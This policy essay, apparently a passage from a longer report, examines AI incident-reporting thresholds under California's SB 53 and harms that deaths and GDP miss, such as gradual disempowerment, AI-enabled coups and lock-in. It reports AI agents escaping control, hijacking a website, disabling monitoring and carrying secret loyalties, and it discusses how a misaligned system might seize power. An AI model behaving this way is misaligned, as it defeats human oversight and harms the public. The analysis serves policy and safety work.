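The case for reporting near misses is that officials need the information most before a disaster. If an AI model injured more than 50 people, the state would probably hear about it without a law. Arnold and Llerena argue that an event should be reported if it is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risk. An unexpected escape would qualify even if it did no damage. They would reserve the narrower, harm-based categories for more burdensome duties.

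Aviation already works this way. US airlines must immediately notify federal investigators of a flight-control failure or an in-flight fire, even if everyone lands safely. Pilots can also confidentially report their own near misses to a system run by NASA.

A harm-based trigger can leave out a lot of information, as OpenAI's 80 losses of control show. Even if none of them injured anyone, officials could learn from them whether escapes were becoming more frequent, which safeguards had failed, and how long companies took to notice. The lack of injuries would not prove that such events are safe. If 80 independent cases included no catastrophe, one could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 4 per cent of similar cases would end in one.

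There is also a reasonable case for leaving SB 53's threshold high. A law about catastrophes can lose its purpose if officials have to read reports about minor incidents, such as an agent opening the wrong file. "Loss of control" is vague enough to include trivial events, and companies may test their models less thoroughly if they have to report every embarrassing result to the government. Other laws already deal with hacking, misleading statements and dangerous business practices. The suit against OpenAI is an example, although its outcome is still unknown.

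The public also learned about the July breach without a mandatory report. OpenAI disclosed its role within about a day of connecting its agents to the attack, and its later account was much more detailed than SB 53 would have required. A report under that law needs little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies, and it is exempt from public records requests.

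But this depended on OpenAI choosing to disclose the breach and on Hugging Face having already announced the attack. In a separate incident in May that Pho describes, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, and the public learned of it only through a Reuters report in September. A company that expects to be sued has good reason to say as little as possible, and lawsuits are a slow way to obtain information. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September and complained in November that OpenAI had mostly supplied public material and redacted messages.

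The high threshold is therefore easier to defend for halting a model than for reporting an incident, since a report is a small burden on a developer compared with what a halt could be. Legislators could deal with the vagueness by listing specific events, such as an agent entering an outside company's systems without permission, escaping an isolated test or disabling its monitoring. Investigators could usually check these against computer records, without first deciding whether a model had "deceived" anyone or whether catastrophic risk had materially increased.

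Such a list need not lead to many urgent reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest a quick notice for the most serious incidents and periodic summaries for many of the rest, with some reports combined and anonymised. California already requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries don't have to list each loss of control, but legislators could require that without changing the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

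## AI outcomes that deaths and GDP do not register

The breach at Hugging Face injured nobody, so most of California's reporting clauses did not apply to it. Some researchers fear much larger AI outcomes that might also cause no injuries officials could count. People could slowly lose influence over their own economies and governments, or a small group could seize power with AI's help and keep it indefinitely. A collapse could also kill a great many people, but only after years in which nothing crossed a threshold for deaths or output.

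### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system ever tried to take it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
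3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losses in one system spread to the others. For example, companies that grow rich by replacing workers can lobby against rules that would protect workers.
6. In the end people can't command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

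Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60 per cent of it for over a century. An economy like that has to provide much of what people want, because people do most of the work and buying. Governments also depend on people. They need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes.

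They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer while their share of influence shrinks. GDP grows quickly throughout, so neither GDP nor a death toll would register the loss. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, so people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. A death toll would eventually register this.

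*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the most detailed criticism. It accepts that wages may disappear but points out that people will still own capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they do earn wages, governments can tax them at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. The post therefore expects a few people to end up with power, rather than everyone losing it. It guesses that disempowerment of everyone is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, assuming that developers have learned to make AI do what people intend. It adds that handing decisions to such an AI could be very good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

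Defenders of the argument reply that owning something on paper is different from controlling it. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has no say over the rates or the spending. This example also helps the other side, because English kings lost control of taxation partly through the civil wars of the 1640s. Those wars killed roughly 3 or 4 per cent of England's population, which a count of deaths would have registered.

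Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar objection on a larger scale. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse, as if people would do nothing while they lost their livelihoods. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, as did farm labourers in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers have already gone on strike over AI. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

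If Jedlička is right, disempowerment would be more visible than proponents of the idea suppose, because serious resistance often leads to violence. But the deaths would come from fighting between people, so officials using a threshold for deaths caused by AI would have to decide whether to count those from a riot over lost jobs.

### Accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden AI takeover with an "accumulative" path to catastrophe, in which different AI systems cause modest harm in separate parts of society, such as finance, politics and the media. On this path, the harms reinforce one another and make society less able to recover from shocks. Eventually a shock that a healthier society could have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

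Her scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 per cent of people control over 70 per cent of global wealth, and fabricated video has made public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

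This outcome would show up in both deaths and GDP within weeks of the blackout, but that would be about 15 years after the damage began, when little could be done about the causes. Investigators would probably also trace the disaster to the cyberattack, which was only the final shock.

The single-incident clause in the state laws would exclude even $1 trillion of property damage if it came from 2,000 separate incidents of $500 million each.

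Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. That connection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but not to expect it to be permanent. Rodriguez's work on recovery suggests that survivors would probably rebuild.

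Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that governments should monitor each sector for early signs of instability, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. But she leaves setting the "critical thresholds" to later work, so for now there is no better number to replace a death toll. Jedlička thinks she underestimates how much people would push back along the way. Kasirzadeh does allow for temporary recoveries in her scenario, but she says little about who would bring them about.

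### AI-assisted seizure of power

A coup usually needs a lot of people. *AI-enabled coups* begins from the observation that even dictators rely on others, because armies need personnel and governments need civil servants. Those people can refuse to cooperate. An AI system that outperformed experts in weapons development, strategy and hacking could do much of their work, and Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies three ways this could help a small group:

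- Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone.
- Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A few people could gain exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

Forethought thinks that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects, and that they could succeed even in an established democracy.

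The number of deaths in an AI-assisted coup would depend mainly on how hard people resisted. The Thai army overthrew an elected government in 2006 without bloodshed. In Chile, the regime that took power in 1973 killed or "disappeared" more than 3,000 people, many of them after the coup had succeeded. Overwhelming AI capabilities might make a coup less bloody by convincing opponents that resistance was hopeless. GDP might not fall either, since the plotters would want a working economy.

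California's definition of catastrophic risk would probably not cover a coup in which a president ordered loyal AI systems to seize the parliament, even if more than 50 people died, unless the plotters used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The president would be supervising the systems, so they would not be acting on their own or evading their user's control. The definition is more likely to cover an AI with a secret loyalty, since it would be evading its developer's or user's control, but someone would have to discover the loyalty first.

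The argument's weakest assumption is that a small group would have exclusive access to highly capable AI. The group would lose much of its advantage if courts, opposition parties and different branches of the armed forces had equally capable systems. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would also have to trust their AI systems with the takeover, and could not easily use people to check them. A misaligned system might therefore take power for itself.

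### Lock-in

A small group that seized power would still face the problems that have ended every past regime. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, discuss several of them, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and technological or social change that favours new values. They argue that AI could remove these sources of instability. Their reasoning has three parts:

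1. Computers could preserve a detailed record of someone's values without errors.
2. Institutions run by AI as capable as people could carry out those values competently.
3. The same institutions could prevent rebellions, invasions and other disruption.

*AGI and Lock-in* concludes that it would be technically feasible to build AGI-based institutions that would probably pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This doesn't imply that anyone will build them.

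*Weak point in most important century lock-in*, an earlier essay that takes lock-in seriously, concedes that its own case for it was "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues have since made a much fuller case, but it depends on AI systems keeping their goals unchanged. People's values seem to be a loose collection of habits and intuitions, which experience can alter. If future AI systems work the same way, their values might drift too. They could check one another against the original record, but a flaw they all shared might go unnoticed.

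A locked-in regime, like any secure tyranny, might never cross a threshold for deaths or output, and measuring lock-in directly would also be difficult. Under one definition in *What is lock-in*, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time, which nobody can observe in advance. The definition also covers good outcomes, such as a permanent ban on slavery in every future society, which few people would call a catastrophe.

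### Twenty years of growth without a death

The existing thresholds could fail badly. Suppose AI makes world output grow by 20 per cent a year for 20 years and never kills anyone. The share of income that people control halves every five years, while automated companies receive the rest and reinvest it as their AI systems decide. The share of major business and government decisions that people could still reverse falls from 95 per cent to 2 per cent.

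| | Start | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output, compared with the start | 1 | 2.5 times | 6.2 times | 38 times |
| Share of income that people control | 100% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| Average human income, with a stable population | 1 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2.4 times |
| Major decisions that people could reverse | 95% | 60% | 25% | 2% |
| Deaths | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average person's income grows by about 4.4 per cent a year, because output grows faster than the human share falls (1.20 × 0.87 = 1.044). Few rich countries have managed that for 20 years, so most people would probably think things were going well. Elections would continue. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar future, in which elected representatives approve whatever the algorithms recommend, and governments rush to help industries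 that visibly collapse while nobody deals with people's slower loss of influence.

| Threshold | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths, or 10 or 15% of humanity | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| More than $1 billion in property damage in one incident | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| World GDP down by more than half for over a decade | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
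| Anything "at least as bad as" Bostrom's two benchmarks | Not crossed | Disputed | Arguably crossed |
| Risk threshold based on expected deaths | Depends on the forecast | Depends on the forecast | Depends on the forecast |
| 10^26 operations of training compute | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
| OpenAI's capability thresholds for AI self-improvement | Probably crossed | Probably crossed | Probably crossed |
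| People can reverse fewer than half of major decisions | Not crossed | Crossed | Crossed |

Developers cross the compute threshold before the story begins, so the threshold can't distinguish year 5 from year 20. The capability thresholds would give warning that AI could do its own research, but they would not show who received the income. The GDP row compares output with its level at the start. On the path reading, which compares output with the forecast, output would be less than half the forecast by year 9 if forecasters had expected growth of 30 per cent. That shortfall would show disappointing growth, but not the loss of control.

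Only the measure of reversible decisions shows the change, and not until sometime between years 5 and 10. At a uniform tax rate, people would be paying only a quarter of all taxes by year 10, so governments would already have less reason to listen to them.

The harm might not show up in a death toll until much later. If growth slowed to 5 per cent after year 20 while the human share kept halving every five years, average income would fall by almost 9 per cent a year. It would be back at its starting level by about year 30 and would keep falling even as GDP kept rising, with hunger coming some time after that.

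The scenario makes the large assumption that people don't control the automated companies. If people owned the shares and could replace the managers, their share of income would not fall in this way. Taxes could also change the result. If governments took half of the automated companies' income and gave it to people, as the critic of gradual disempowerment suggests, and the tax did not slow growth, people would receive 75 per cent of all income in year 5 and 53 per cent in year 20. Their average income in year 20 would be 20 times its starting level.

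But by then about 88 per cent of their income would come from the government. Kulveit and colleagues warn about this kind of dependence. Redistribution would protect people only as long as the state chose to continue it, and people would have little economic power to insist that it did.

### Three different failures

The thresholds fail for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Sometimes they measure the wrong quantity. Lowering the threshold to a single death would make no difference in the 20-year scenario, because nobody dies. In other cases deaths and GDP measure the loss well enough but change too late for anyone to prevent it, so earlier warning signs would help. The harm may also come from so many AI systems that nobody can attribute it to one model or incident. A law that gives each developer duties for its own models would then miss it.

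| Outcome | Would deaths or GDP measure the loss? | Would they change in time? | Could investigators trace it to one model or incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Only in the absolute form | No | No |
| Accumulative risk | Yes | No | Only the final shock |
| AI-assisted seizure of power | Only if it was violent | Probably not | Probably |
| Lock-in | No | No | Perhaps, if one system enforced it |
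| AI-assisted pandemic | Yes | Partly | Often |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Yes, mainly through damage | Partly | Often |

Pandemics and cyberattacks suit the existing thresholds much better. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps how different AI dangers would lead to harm. For biological and chemical weapons, the path is short. A model has a dangerous capability, someone uses it to make and release a weapon, and people die. Evaluators can test a single model for the capability before the model's release. Chin contrasts this with harm from interactions among many AI agents, which nobody can trace to a single agent.

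A low death threshold can give useful warning of a pandemic, because the death toll starts small and grows. If deaths doubled every week, it would take almost 25 weeks to go from 50 deaths to 15 per cent of humanity. Real epidemics slow as people change their behaviour and become immune, which would leave more time. Health officials could use those months to isolate patients and develop vaccines, while investigators looked for the source.

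Cyberattacks also leave evidence. Companies report lost data and broken machines, and insurers put a value on many losses, as they did after NotPetya. Damage figures miss some important attacks, such as the theft of military secrets, and investigators don't always find the attacker. But an attack that shut down a country's hospitals would quickly produce numbers that everyone understood.

### Measures of human control

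Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the loss of human influence directly. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. For culture, statisticians could estimate how much of the content that is widely consumed is made by people. For politics, the complexity of new laws could serve as a proxy for whether citizens can understand them.

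All of these figures can be manipulated. A company could pay someone to click "approve" on every AI decision and record each decision as human. It could also shift profits on paper from its AI systems to its human staff if the law taxed AI income more heavily. A government could make its laws look simpler by moving the difficult parts into guidance that AI writes.

An auditor could catch the fake approvals by secretly inserting bad recommendations. An official who approved 95 out of 100 of them would have little real control, even if the records showed otherwise. The test would work only if the inserted errors were as hard to spot as real ones and nobody warned the official.

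*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in people's everyday use of AI, suggests also comparing the values expressed in work people do with AI and work they do without it. If the values differ, and the AI-assisted work outsells the other work because it is cheaper, the economy could drift away from what people value. But a difference might also mean that AI had helped people think more carefully, so someone would have to judge which values were better.

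Official definitions of "loss of control" would not help much here. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) quotes the EU code of practice, which refers to people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. In the 20-year scenario, people could shut down any single model, but they could not do without all of them at once. The paper also distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI undermines human oversight, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising it. The scenario involves only passive loss, so it would not cross a threshold written for escapes and deception.

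A measure of human control can also raise a false alarm. If an AI makes better medical decisions than doctors do, and patients prefer it, the share of decisions made by humans falls even though people are getting what they want. Counting the decisions that people could reverse, rather than those they make themselves, partly avoids this problem.

### Irreversibility and recoverability

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats disempowerment as an existential catastrophe only if humanity permanently loses its influence and any realistic way of restoring it. This would exclude a decade-long loss that voters could later reverse. But officials can't confirm that a loss is permanent while there is still time to prevent it, just as they can't confirm in the first year of a slump that it will last a decade.

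They could instead estimate how long it would take to undo a change. The paper lists some conditions that keep disempowerment reversible, such as real decision rights, replacements for the AI systems, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Each suggests a practical test. For example, a hospital could try to work for a day without AI, and a ministry could check whether it could replace its AI supplier within 90 days.

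An institution can lose the ability to work without AI on a fairly predictable date. Suppose a benefits agency needs 1,000 trained people to make payments without AI and currently has 4,000. If 15 per cent leave each year and the agency trains no replacements, it will have too few after about eight and a half years. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, so many professions could lose this ability at once. A rule could require the agency to hire before the number fell below 2,000, more than four years before it would have too few.

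Managers could game the test by holding drills on quiet days or counting retired staff who would never return. Surprise inspections would make that harder, but they would cost money and disrupt services, so governments would probably reserve them for essential functions such as electricity, payments and defence. Even if every agency could operate without AI, citizens might be unable to make their leaders stop using it.

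### Wellbeing and public opinion

In its work with AI-risk sceptics and people concerned about AI, the Forecasting Research Institute also considered outcomes defined by wellbeing and public opinion. Both measures can capture losses that neither kill people nor damage the economy.

Surveys ask people around the world to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the average answer is between 5 and 6. A threshold could be a two-point fall in the worldwide average that lasts five years. This threshold might detect a miserable tyranny or mass unemployment that GDP missed. But in the 20-year scenario, the average might rise because people would be more than twice as rich. Kulveit and colleagues also imagine cheap virtual worlds and new drugs that keep powerless people content. An AI company could raise the score with flattering chatbots, and people living under a dictator might be afraid to answer honestly.

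Polls could address the question of control more directly by asking whether people think they have a real say over their government, or whether they accept the role that AI plays in it. But by then AI systems might produce most of the news and entertainment that shape those opinions, and a company that wanted to hand more decisions to AI would have a strong incentive to persuade people to approve.

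Pollsters could avoid this by asking people today to judge descriptions of possible futures, then comparing later events with their answers, which future propaganda could not change. But this would make today's values the standard. Many Europeans in 1700 would have been appalled by religious freedom and votes for women, so a threshold based on their opinions would have classed moral progress as a disaster.

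### The case for keeping to deaths and damage

Governments have good reasons not to put any of these measures into emergency law. The outcomes are speculative. Nobody has seen an AI-enabled coup or a society run by automated companies, and most economists think growth of 20 per cent a year is extremely unlikely in the near future. Pandemics and cyberattacks, by contrast, have already happened many times without AI, so a government with limited money and attention could reasonably deal with those first.

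The critic of gradual disempowerment adds that a gradual danger leaves time to respond, and that once the problem begins, people will understand it better and have powerful AI to help solve it. This is persuasive for the early years, when people still have plenty of influence, but less so if their ability to respond also declines. The argument also doesn't apply to coups, which the critic agrees may become obvious only when it is too late.

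Vague triggers are dangerous. Chin defines catastrophic risk broadly, to include severe disruption of the world's social and political order as well as millions of deaths. That definition works well in a research paper, but if it were in a statute, a president could call an opponent's election victory a severe disruption, or accuse a disliked AI company of eroding human control and take over its models. Heads of state are also high on Forethought's list of people who might attempt an AI-enabled coup, so a vague emergency power over AI could help one of the most likely plotters.

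A threshold of 50 deaths is much harder to abuse, so it restrains the government as well as the companies. Journalists and courts can check the number, and a government that wants to act has to produce evidence outsiders can understand. Even when the threshold concerns a forecast, officials must explain how more than 50 people could come to harm.

Measuring these outcomes does not have to give anyone emergency powers, though. A statistical office could publish AI's share of GDP every year, and auditors could report how often officials catch planted mistakes. Voters and legislators could then debate what the figures meant. If the measures proved misleading or easy to game, they would do far less harm than if a government had already used them to shut down an industry.

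Legislators can also write precise rules that don't depend on deaths or money. Constitutions already forbid a president to stay in office after the term ends or to stop the legislature from meeting, and a court can act on a violation even if nobody has died. Similar rules could require the armed forces to use AI systems that refuse illegal orders, and to let independent inspectors check those systems for secret loyalties. These rules would be most useful against a coup. They would not be broken in the 20-year scenario, where every election takes place on time and every leader obeys the law.
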